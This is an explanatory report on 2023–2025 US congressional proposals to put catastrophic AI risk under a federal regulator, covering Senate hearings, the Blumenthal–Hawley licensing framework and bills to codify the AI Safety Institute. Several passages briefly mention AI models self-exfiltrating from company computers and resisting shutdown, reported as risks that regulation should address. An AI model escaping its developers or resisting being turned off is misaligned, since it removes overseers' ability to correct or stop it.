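# Congressional proposals to give catastrophic AI risk to a federal regulator, 2023–2025

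## What it means to give an AI risk to a regulator

Between 2023 and 2025, members of Congress proposed several ways to put a federal body in charge of severe risks from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, but none of the proposals became law. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, released a plan for a licensing body. In 2024, members of both chambers introduced bills to write the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into law. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, and several colleagues introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing program at the Energy Department.

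### The models and the risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the spring of 2023, that meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Being general-purpose makes such a model awkward for lawmakers, because its risks do not follow from what its developer sells it for. The same model can write a joke, fix a computer program or explain a laboratory procedure.

Each bill therefore has to write its own legal definition of these models, usually based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bills of 2024 and 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Training compute is convenient for a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a stand-in for what the finished model can do, which is what worries people.

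Such a model can cause severe harm in two ways. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. Loss of control is an AI system acting against or beyond what its developers and operators intend, in ways they may be unable to correct or stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example of each at a May 2023 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The misuse example is a person creating a new biological agent with a model's help. For loss of control, Altman described a test OpenAI had used to see whether a model can replicate itself and "self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself out of the company's computers and keep running elsewhere.

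Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. A company can reduce misuse by building a model that refuses dangerous requests, or by screening its customers. Neither step helps against a model that escapes during internal testing, before it has any customers. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell (2023) told senators that the general problem is how people can permanently keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. The bills describe loss of control in quite different legal terms, and some barely mention it.

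### How Congress creates a regulator

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. To create a new one, Congress passes a statute that names the agency and specifies which companies or activities it covers and what those companies must do. The statute also has to specify what the agency may forbid and the penalty for disobeying, because a duty without a penalty is hard to enforce.

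At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, used nuclear power as his example. Anyone who wants to build a nuclear plant (the covered party) must first get a license (the duty) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the agency). Graham wanted the same for AI, with an agency that could also take the license away.

A president can do some of this without Congress by ordering existing agencies to study or test AI. But an executive order cannot give an agency powers that no statute grants, and the next president can cancel it. These limits explain the interest in codifying (writing into statute) bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, which so far exist only by executive decision.

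News coverage often leaves unclear how far a proposal has got. A framework is a statement of principles, with no bill number and no legal text to vote on. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley plan was a framework. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarized it in five pillars and noted news reports that a bill was expected to follow. An introduced bill is a legal text that a member of the House or Senate has submitted. Any member can do this, so introduction alone is weak evidence of support.

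The chamber then refers the bill to a committee. In the Senate this is nearly always the one committee responsible for the bill's main subject, while the House may divide a bill among several. Most bills stop there. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the committee's chair chooses which ones get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, but a bill can advance without one. It normally does need a markup, the meeting at which committee members amend the text and vote on it. If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill, which means sending the text to the full chamber. A subcommittee can hold hearings but cannot report a bill.

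Even a bill that a committee has reported may never get a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. Getting a vote is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority can't end debate on a bill. Opponents can threaten to talk indefinitely (a filibuster), and supporters can stop them only through a procedure called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, must agree. Debate can then last at most 30 more hours. The final vote takes only a simple majority, but a contested bill usually needs the 60 votes to get that far. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse.

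Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but the Congressional Research Service calls successful overrides rare, so sponsors generally have to accommodate the president beforehand. A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. When the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, its unfinished bills expired, and sponsors who wanted to continue had to introduce new ones. The 119th Congress runs until January 2027.

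### Five levels of power

The proposals differ most in what an agency could do when a developer refuses to comply. The table ranks five kinds of power from weakest to strongest. This ranking is only an aid to comparison and does not appear in any statute or bill.

| Power | What the developer must do | What the agency may do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may offer a model for examination | Test what developers offer, and give advice |
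| Mandatory reporting | Tell the agency specified facts, such as the results of its own safety tests | Demand the information, and penalize silence or false statements |
| Mandatory testing | Hand over the model, or run the tests that the agency prescribes | Penalize a refusal; a bad result does not by itself stop the release |
| Review with power to forbid release | Submit the model before release | Block the release if the risk is too high |
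| Licensing | Get permission before starting the activity | Grant, refuse or withdraw permission |

The last two rows differ in what happens if the agency does nothing. Under a review, the developer can go ahead unless the agency objects, so a slow or understaffed agency would let models through. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for approval, so the same agency would cause delays.

Real proposals mix these levels, and the ranking can be misleading. A large daily fine for skipping a test may constrain a company more than a license that the agency grants to every applicant. The activity that triggers the duty also matters. A rule that applies only at release leaves the developer free to train a model and use it internally, however strong the agency's powers over release.

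### The starting point in 2023

In early 2023 no federal agency had a statutory duty to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. Agencies instead promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Those laws can apply to a discriminatory hiring tool or a deceptive product, but they make no agency responsible for finding out, before release, whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

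In March 2023, Merve Hickok told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the laws, and the government the expertise, to manage the changes under way (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Hickok and Rotenberg advocate AI regulation, but two months later the IBM witness who opposed a new AI agency also conceded that laws were lacking. "We don't have an agency that regulates the technology," she told Graham.

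### The hearing of May 2023

That exchange took place on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI methods.

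Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He argued that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Much of the questioning stayed close to that comparison, covering election misinformation, musicians' copyrights, local news, children, and whether people could sue. A press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office the same day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), has much the same emphasis.

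Catastrophic risk came up almost by accident. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, but he did not specify any.

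His proposal for a regulator was more definite. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, on purpose or not, to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman named three, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript records:

- a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and can withdraw the license;
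- safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before deployment;
- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency.

Licensing is the top level of the table, and in his opening statement Altman applied it to developing models as well as releasing them. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not mean it for the models of 2023 but for later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

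Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the legal line should go. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest, though Congress would have to keep changing it and would need to lower it if researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the line by capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create novel biological agents. Capabilities are closer to the danger, but nobody can test them before a model exists, so an agency that licenses training, as in Altman's plan, has to rely on compute or on a forecast.

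Altman's support for licensing invited suspicion because a license that few companies can obtain may also protect the ones that have it. Senator Richard Durbin, the committee's chairman, could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Altman wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, whose models anyone can download. GeekWire (2023) reported that he thought oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That answers part of the objection but leaves open who would staff the agency. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send names of other candidates.

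Marcus also wanted an agency, and told Durbin that it should probably be a Cabinet-level organization because of the number of risks and the technical knowledge required. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before companies may sell them. A developer would have to make a safety case, explaining to qualified outside reviewers why a model's benefits outweigh its harms. The agency would monitor models after release and could order a recall. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, a program that outside developers had built weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to other software. It could reach the internet and write code, and no outside body had checked whether it was a security risk. Marcus would make the safety case a condition of a license, so his scheme belongs with Altman's at the top of the table, at least for release.

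Montgomery disagreed with both. IBM favored "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk is greatest, rather than the technology itself. She argued that existing agencies had authority in their own fields, and that Congress should not slow down action on present harms. Her argument has some merit, because a new agency takes years to build and a bank regulator knows more about lending than an AI agency would.

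Regulating uses is harder for frontier models, though, because, as Hirono pointed out, one tool can produce both a harmless joke and an election fraud. Rules about uses work when a company chooses a use and takes responsibility for it. They work poorly when someone else misuses the model, and when a model acts against its developer's wishes, there is no chosen use to regulate.

Montgomery's position also softened under questioning. She conceded that some tools might need a license. She agreed with Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that the existing agencies were short of money and legal powers, and she said "absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a specific, nimble monitoring agency.

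The law firm Pillsbury (2023) counted four senators at the hearing who supported the idea of a federal AI agency: Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch of Vermont. Supporting the idea did not mean agreeing on a design. Hirono said she could not yet imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Graham warned that controls would never be quite right unless they also dealt with China. Durbin, though enthusiastic, doubted that Congress could respond quickly enough or with enough expertise, and noted that the Senate had been created to slow things down.

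## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley released their one-page Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act in early September 2023. The first of its five parts is a licensing regime for AI developers under a new independent body. Several of the framework's ideas had come up on July 25, at the subcommittee's only hearing since the one in May.

### The July hearing

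Blumenthal already wanted an agency. In his opening statement, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he said the agency should not only write rules but also invest in research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape human control, such as one that resists being turned off. Seven AI companies had just made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

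The witnesses were Stuart Russell; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current models; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. According to the Senate record, Russell supported licensing, a national agency and third-party testing. He expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output, and thought a technology of that size needed an overall regulator. Bengio wanted licenses for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risk. He roughly estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely.

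Amodei was more interested in tests than in licenses. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology, and found that existing models could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed for a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought models might supply all of it within two or three years. He therefore wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as they were in place by about 2025 or 2026. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without money for better measurement any regulator would be a "rubber stamp".

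Blumenthal then raised incident reporting. Airlines have to report accidents to the government, but an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would support such a duty, and it became one of the license conditions in September.

### The licensing pillar

The framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

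In May, OpenAI had argued for regulating powerful models and IBM for regulating risky uses. The framework regulates both. The GPT-4 trigger goes further than OpenAI had asked, because GPT-4 was already on sale and Altman had said that licensing was for later systems. The trigger for high-risk uses puts the duty on the model's developer, but often a customer decides what to use the model for, and the developer may not know.

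To get a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, meaning control over the data that goes into the model;
- reporting of adverse incidents.

The four conditions apply to the company, and the framework does not require the model itself to pass a safety test. Altman and Amodei had both wanted models to pass such tests before release. Under the framework, a company could test a model, find that it gives real help with a biological weapon, file the result and still meet all four conditions. A statute that copied the framework word for word might therefore work more like mandatory testing than licensing.

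The oversight body could audit companies that apply for licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. (Both senators had been state attorneys general.) Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the "revolving door" of officials moving between the two. The body would also report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. The framework omits the research on countermeasures that Blumenthal had proposed in July and does not deal directly with loss of control.

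The framework has four other pillars. The liability pillar would let both the oversight body and private citizens take action against AI companies for harm. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Under the transparency pillar, the body would run a public database of models, with reports of serious incidents and of failures that cause harm. The export pillar gives the body no role. The consumer pillar requires "safety brakes" in high-risk situations. Its examples are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review, not emergency stops.

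### Gaps in the text

The one-page framework leaves out details that would determine how much power the regulator had. Readers would not expect a document that short to be as detailed as a statute, and Blumenthal invited criticism of it.

The framework sets no technical threshold for "sophisticated" models, such as a compute figure or a list of capabilities, so the developer of a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not tell whether it had to register. Using GPT-4 as a benchmark also means the rule would cover more companies as training got cheaper.

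The framework lists the programs an applicant needs, but it gives no test for refusing a license to an applicant that has them, or for revoking a license. It also sets no penalty for operating without one. It calls the licensing body "independent" but doesn't specify its legal form, so Congress could have created a commission with several members or an agency with one head. Blumenthal had said in July that the body's name mattered less than its enforcement power and funding.

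The framework does not make clear whether registering and being licensed are the same act. It says companies must "register", and the next sentence refers to "licensing requirements", which include registering information about their models. If registering is enough, a company need not wait for permission. The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, described the companies' duty as one to register. Crowell & Moring's client note *Oversight of AI* (2023) had companies registering and then pursuing a license. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took the framework to mean that companies would have to apply for a license and receive it (*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, 2023).

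### The September hearing

The subcommittee discussed the framework on September 12 with three witnesses: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith was the strongest supporter, calling the framework a "strong and positive step" in written testimony quoted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). At the hearing he said that licensing was essential for the most advanced models and the riskiest applications, though it could not deal with every harm. He did not want a single agency to take over everything, and said that the FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI involved.

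Ossoff asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it. Smith said it would be mostly for deployment. He compared a model to a new aircraft, which Boeing can build but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify before an airline can fly it. A developer would train a model and then need a license to release it, and might also have to tell the regulator when a training run began and ended. Smith's version is narrower than the framework's wording, which refers to companies "developing" models, and it leaves internal use unlicensed.

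Microsoft had a commercial interest in the licensing rules. Hawley had cited press reports in July that its stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent, so Smith was discussing rules for a close partner's main product. Smith also wanted to license companies that run cloud data centers, which the framework does not do, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Microsoft is one of the largest such companies, so his proposal would have put its own business under the regulator too.

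Hawley pressed Smith on why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith replied that the framework had a licensing obligation because he wasn't asking for trust, but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

Dally opposed licensing the creation of models. He argued that risk depends on the application: a model that helps choose a medical procedure can kill someone, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power and make people uncomfortable. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, so he objected to the GPT-4 trigger but not to the one for risky uses.

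Dally also dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, arguing that people decide how much power to give a model and can keep a human between its output and any serious harm. That is a reasonable rule for a power grid, but it depends on every user following it, and Auto-GPT was already an attempt to let a chatbot act on its own. In July, Amodei had said that such systems did not work very well yet but showed where the technology was going. Dally's written testimony, as Crowell & Moring summarized it, acknowledged that frontier models may have unexpected capabilities that are difficult to detect, and a rule about uses does little to address capabilities nobody has detected.

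Hartzog called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures", necessary but not enough, because companies turn them into box-checking exercises without changing their business models. Two of the framework's main tools, audits and mandatory company programs, are open to this criticism. He wanted Congress to ask first whether some systems should exist at all, and to ban practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. But he praised the framework for combining several kinds of tools.

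Senator Kennedy said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take small steps. He preferred his own short bill with Senator Brian Schatz, which would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated something and who owned the system. Senator Hirono wondered what a comprehensive measure could mean for a technology that anyone can use for anything, when other regulators already cover many of those uses. Blumenthal answered such doubts by saying that laws on airline and drug safety don't remove the need for rules on cars and medical devices.

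### The case against licensing, and the replies

The suspicion that licensing would protect large companies carried over from May. Hawley had said in July that control of AI by a handful of companies and governments was a huge problem. Smith agreed that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one. The Center for AI Policy suggested a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those used for fraud detection. That would spare many small companies, but not a start-up that wants to compete with GPT-4. The cost of a license application would probably be small for such a start-up compared with the cost of training a large model, which Bengio put at around $100 million. A long licensing delay would still hurt a start-up more than it would hurt Microsoft.

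Open-source developers might be unable to get a license that required control after release, because they can't recall a model that others have copied and may never hear about an incident. Bengio saw this lack of control as a reason for governments to stop companies from openly releasing more large models, since adapting a published model to a harmful task costs very little compared with training one. Blumenthal was less certain. He called open source an extraordinary resource but noted that people had already altered the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images without consent.

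Smith's compromise was to run open-source models in data centers with their own safety controls, but this works only if users choose those data centers. Dally pointed out that even a very large model fits on a big USB drive, and Ossoff asked how anyone could police a model running on an offline device. Exempting small developers also looks risky. Smith imagined an academic who builds a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, one of which could help create a pandemic virus, and a licensing rule based on size would miss that model.

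Dally also objected that if people can't create models in the United States, they will create them somewhere else. Smith expected like-minded governments to coordinate, and compared the task to banking, where know-your-customer rules have done some good, though imperfectly. Blumenthal argued that other countries often follow American safety rules. He cited Boeing's 737 MAX, which had to be redesigned after it crashed, and said foreign airlines waited for the United States to approve it again. The example is awkward because the FAA had certified the plane before the crashes.

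Blumenthal himself said in July that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate. His remedy was to let people sue, so that a company could not escape the law by winning over its regulator. The framework adds the conflict-of-interest rules and a possible role for state attorneys general. These measures address bias and inaction, but a regulator can also depend on companies for knowledge. Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on general AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and said no government agency could match that spending. Strict conflict rules could make the shortage of expertise worse, since many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that build them.

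Russell proposed putting more of the burden on companies. The government would remove a system from the market if it broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and the company could sell it again only after showing that this could never happen again. The threat of removal would give companies a strong reason to understand their systems. But a recall comes after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for a pandemic, and it can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei wanted recalls as a backup in case tests turned out to be wrong.

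The supporters were least specific about where to draw the legal line. Ossoff asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models are most powerful at a given time, or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith called it a critical question that people were still working on, and said the framework's merit was that it started to define the issue. CSET thought Congress would first have to define safety, responsibility and harm. The Center for AI Policy wanted specific criteria in the statute, which the oversight body could adjust as it learned more. It suggested "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. Adjustable criteria are a sensible way to keep the line up to date, but they would also let the agency decide how many companies it regulates, which Congress would have to accept.

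### The bill that did not appear

Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Inside Privacy reported that he had also told CTInsider he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by then.

The deadline passed, and the two senators do not appear to have introduced a bill containing the licensing regime before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, still contained only the original page of principles when AGORA's editors collected the text in September 2024. The subcommittee held another hearing on AI oversight that month, with former employees of OpenAI and Google among the witnesses, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024).

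Other parts of the framework did appear in bills. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from AI a few weeks before the July hearing. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley joined Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Neither bill required Congress to create a new regulator or decide which models were powerful enough to need a license.

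## Bills of 2024 to write the AI Safety Institute into law

The licensing framework was not yet a bill when the Commerce Department, without any new law, set up the AI Safety Institute to test AI models. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and his administration announced the institute two days later. The institute was part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies.

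The institute wrote guidance on testing and examined models that developers agreed to show it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute could not require other companies to give it access.

No statute mentioned the institute. NIST already had general authority from Congress to work on AI standards, so the Commerce Department could create the institute by itself. A later administration could rename it, change its work or close it just as easily. An institute written into law would still need money from Congress each year.

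The two main 2024 bills to codify the institute left testing voluntary, the lowest of the five levels of power. Neither imposed duties on developers, so neither needed a compute threshold. An older bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar did impose duties on companies.

### The Senate bill as introduced

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, on April 18, 2024. Her main Republican partner was Todd Young of Indiana. The bill eventually had nine sponsors, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

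The first version required the head of NIST to establish the institute within a year and appoint a director. The institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It would also help the government use AI and would promote technical standards and innovation.

The institute's many functions would include researching how to measure the safety of models and regularly evaluating what they could do, with red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it as an adversary would) where the director thought it appropriate. It would also study how retraining changes a model's effects, write guidelines for agencies that track harm from AI, and coordinate the sharing of incident data with allied governments.

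A separate section would create a voluntary program to test foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. This category includes many more models than the frontier ones. The institute's director would run the program in coordination with the Energy Department, partly to find unexpected behaviors. A wider testing effort would prioritize security risks, such as cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That effort could use classified facilities at the department's national laboratories if necessary.

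The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority. The test program could not force anyone to disclose information.

### What the committee changed

The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, with a substitute amendment that replaced the whole text, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The substitute gave the institute a firmer legal position by adding it to NIST's founding statute, and shortened the deadline for setting it up from a year to 90 days. But it also reduced the institute's mission to helping with voluntary best practices and dropped the requirement to appoint a director.

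The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, compared the substitute with the House bill in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It warned that having no named leader could slow the AI Safety Institute's decisions, especially in the first year. NIST's director would probably have named one, but the first version of the bill had already provided for a leader.

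The substitute omitted several of the institute's tasks, including research on measuring model safety, regular capability evaluations and work on incidents. The institute might still have been able to do them, because its functions under the substitute "include" those listed. It could also still assess AI systems, using public information or whatever companies volunteered.

But the wording on red-teaming became weaker. The first version had the institute perform it with others, while the substitute had the institute "supporting" it. The Future of Life Institute wanted a body that could test models directly, because it would have resources and expertise that companies are unlikely to have. Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest case, since few people at an AI company are allowed to know which answers would really help someone build one.

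The institute also lost its part in running the test program, which the substitute gave jointly to the head of NIST and the Secretary of Energy. The substitute removed the list of things the program should look for, including unexpected behaviors, but opened the program to makers of robots and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The first version had asked officials to consider models trained on biological data, and the reported text added that such models might contribute to "the creation of a pandemic or biological weapon". The program would end after seven years.

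The substitute protected information that companies chose to share. A company could decide which of its material was confidential, and only the company and the AI Safety Institute could then see it. The public could not get it through a freedom of information request, and other agencies could get only combined data with identifying details removed. The Future of Life Institute accepted the exemption from public disclosure because companies were sharing voluntarily, but it wanted an exception for national security. Without one, the AI Safety Institute might learn from a company's confidential files that a model gave real help with a weapon and be unable to show the evidence to the Defense Department.

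Other changes had little to do with testing. An amendment from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, kept China out of the bill's international AI coalitions until the U.S. Trade Representative found that China was honoring its World Trade Organization commitments. The Future of Life Institute thought this could block useful technical cooperation on safety, and preferred to let the AI Safety Institute's director decide when it was safe to talk to China. That flexibility carries a risk, because sharing methods for finding dangerous capabilities could also help a rival develop them.

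A more contentious amendment, from Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, required the president to prohibit federal agencies from promoting certain ideas about race and sex. One was that designers should make AI systems equitable by preventing disparate impacts, meaning unequal effects on different groups, whether intended or not. The Future of Life Institute considered the ban so broad that it could limit the new institute's research. The ban also made the bill harder for many Democrats to support.

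The substitute authorized no specific sum for the institute. It let NIST hire up to 30 critical technical experts, instead of 15, under a special authority until the end of 2035. The Future of Life Institute treated 30 as the size of the staff and called it extremely restrictive. But the limit seems to apply only to special appointments, so NIST could still have hired other people in the normal way. Young also added a new nonprofit foundation that could accept private donations to support NIST. The Future of Life Institute supported the idea but worried that corporate donors would influence the research, and wanted strict limits on how the foundation could use donations.

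### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, on September 9, 2024. His cosponsors were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the two leaders of the House Science Committee, Republican Frank Lucas and Democrat Zoe Lofgren. Two days later the committee approved an amended version by voice vote, as Tech Policy Press reported.

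As introduced, the bill does not mention the AI Safety Institute by name. It would create a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, led by the head of NIST or someone that official chose. The center's purposes are broader than those in the Senate substitute. The center would advance the science of measuring AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety, help develop voluntary standards, and improve how well state and local governments, universities, companies and the public understand the risks.

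The bill permits the center to evaluate the capabilities and limitations of AI systems but doesn't require it to. NIST must support research on risks "across several timescales", which can include dangers that today's models don't yet pose. It must also assess how people could deploy AI in ways that threaten economic or national security.

The bill authorizes $10 million for the 2025 fiscal year, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. The bill requires the center to be established only if appropriations are available, so the center might never have opened even if the bill had passed. The full $10 million would have been about a tenth of what Yoshua Bengio had told senators it cost to train a large model.

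The section creating the center would expire after six years. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the bill would extend NIST's special hiring authority from 2027 to 2029. If the bill had passed in late 2024, that authority would have expired before the center did, and the Future of Life Institute warned of staff shortages.

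The most disputed clause bars every federal, state, local and tribal agency from regulating a company on the basis of information it shares with NIST for this work. If a developer gave the center its own test results showing that its model can help make a nerve agent, regulators could not use those results against the developer and would have to find the evidence some other way.

The clause is meant to encourage companies to share information, since they would share less if doing so could lead to penalties. But it would apply even in an emergency, and the Future of Life Institute called it "highly risky". The clause covers information that a company provides, but it is unclear whether it also covers what the center discovers by testing a model. If it does, voluntary testing could make some evidence harder for regulators to use.

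| | Senate bill, as reported | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Money | No specific sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| End date | None for the institute; seven years for the test program | Six years |
| Special hires | 30, until the end of 2035 | The existing 15, until 2029 |
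| Company participation in testing | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Limits on regulation | No new enforcement authority for NIST's director | No new regulatory authority for any agency, and no use of shared information to regulate the company that shared it |

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced *S. 3312* (2023) with four other senators on November 15, 2023, two weeks after the announcement of the AI Safety Institute. The bill was the stronger Commerce Department option in 2024. It classified AI systems by how people use them, and Axios (2023) called its certification regime for "critical-impact" systems its most notable feature. These systems help make decisions in areas such as criminal justice or the operation of critical infrastructure, where a mistake could seriously threaten people's safety or constitutional rights.

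The certification process, as Senator Thune's office (2024) described it when the committee took up the bill, would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department writes standards for testing and evaluating critical-impact systems, and submits them for public comment.
2. A company that deploys such a system certifies for itself that it meets the standards.
3. If a standard does not suit the system, the company can apply to the department for an exemption.
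4. If the company discovers that the system does not meet a standard, it must tell the department immediately and provide a plan to fix the problem.
5. The department can order the company to do more than it has proposed.

The company would also have to carry out a detailed risk assessment. Companies deploying "high-impact" systems, a less strictly regulated category, would send transparency reports to the department, according to Publicnow's (2024) copy of the release.

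American carmakers work under a similar system. They certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if the cars do not. Brad Smith's aircraft comparison had implied a stricter system, in which the government approves a product before release. Self-certification needs fewer government experts and causes less delay. But the company judges its own system and has to report a failure only after discovering it, so a company that tests poorly may have little to report.

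By the table of powers, the bill is clearly stronger than the two codification bills because it combines mandatory reporting with something close to mandatory testing. For frontier models, it has the same problem as IBM's "precision regulation", because coverage depends on how a model is used. A model that helps run a power grid would be covered for that use, but its ability to give a stranger instructions for a weapon would not bring it under the bill.

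The Future of Life Institute therefore wanted the definition to include advanced general-purpose AI. It also wanted to add a review that would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a system off the market if a company's reports showed an unacceptable risk. It asked Congress to remove companies' right to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and to make the maximum fine grow with a company's revenue, since a fixed maximum would have little effect on the largest developers.

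The Commerce Committee advanced S. 3312 on July 31, 2024, the same day as Cantwell's bill, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*.

### Support for codification, and the end of the Congress

The House bill had a broad group of supporters. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eleven endorsers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. The Center for AI Policy, which had wanted Congress to license the most powerful models, is also on the list.

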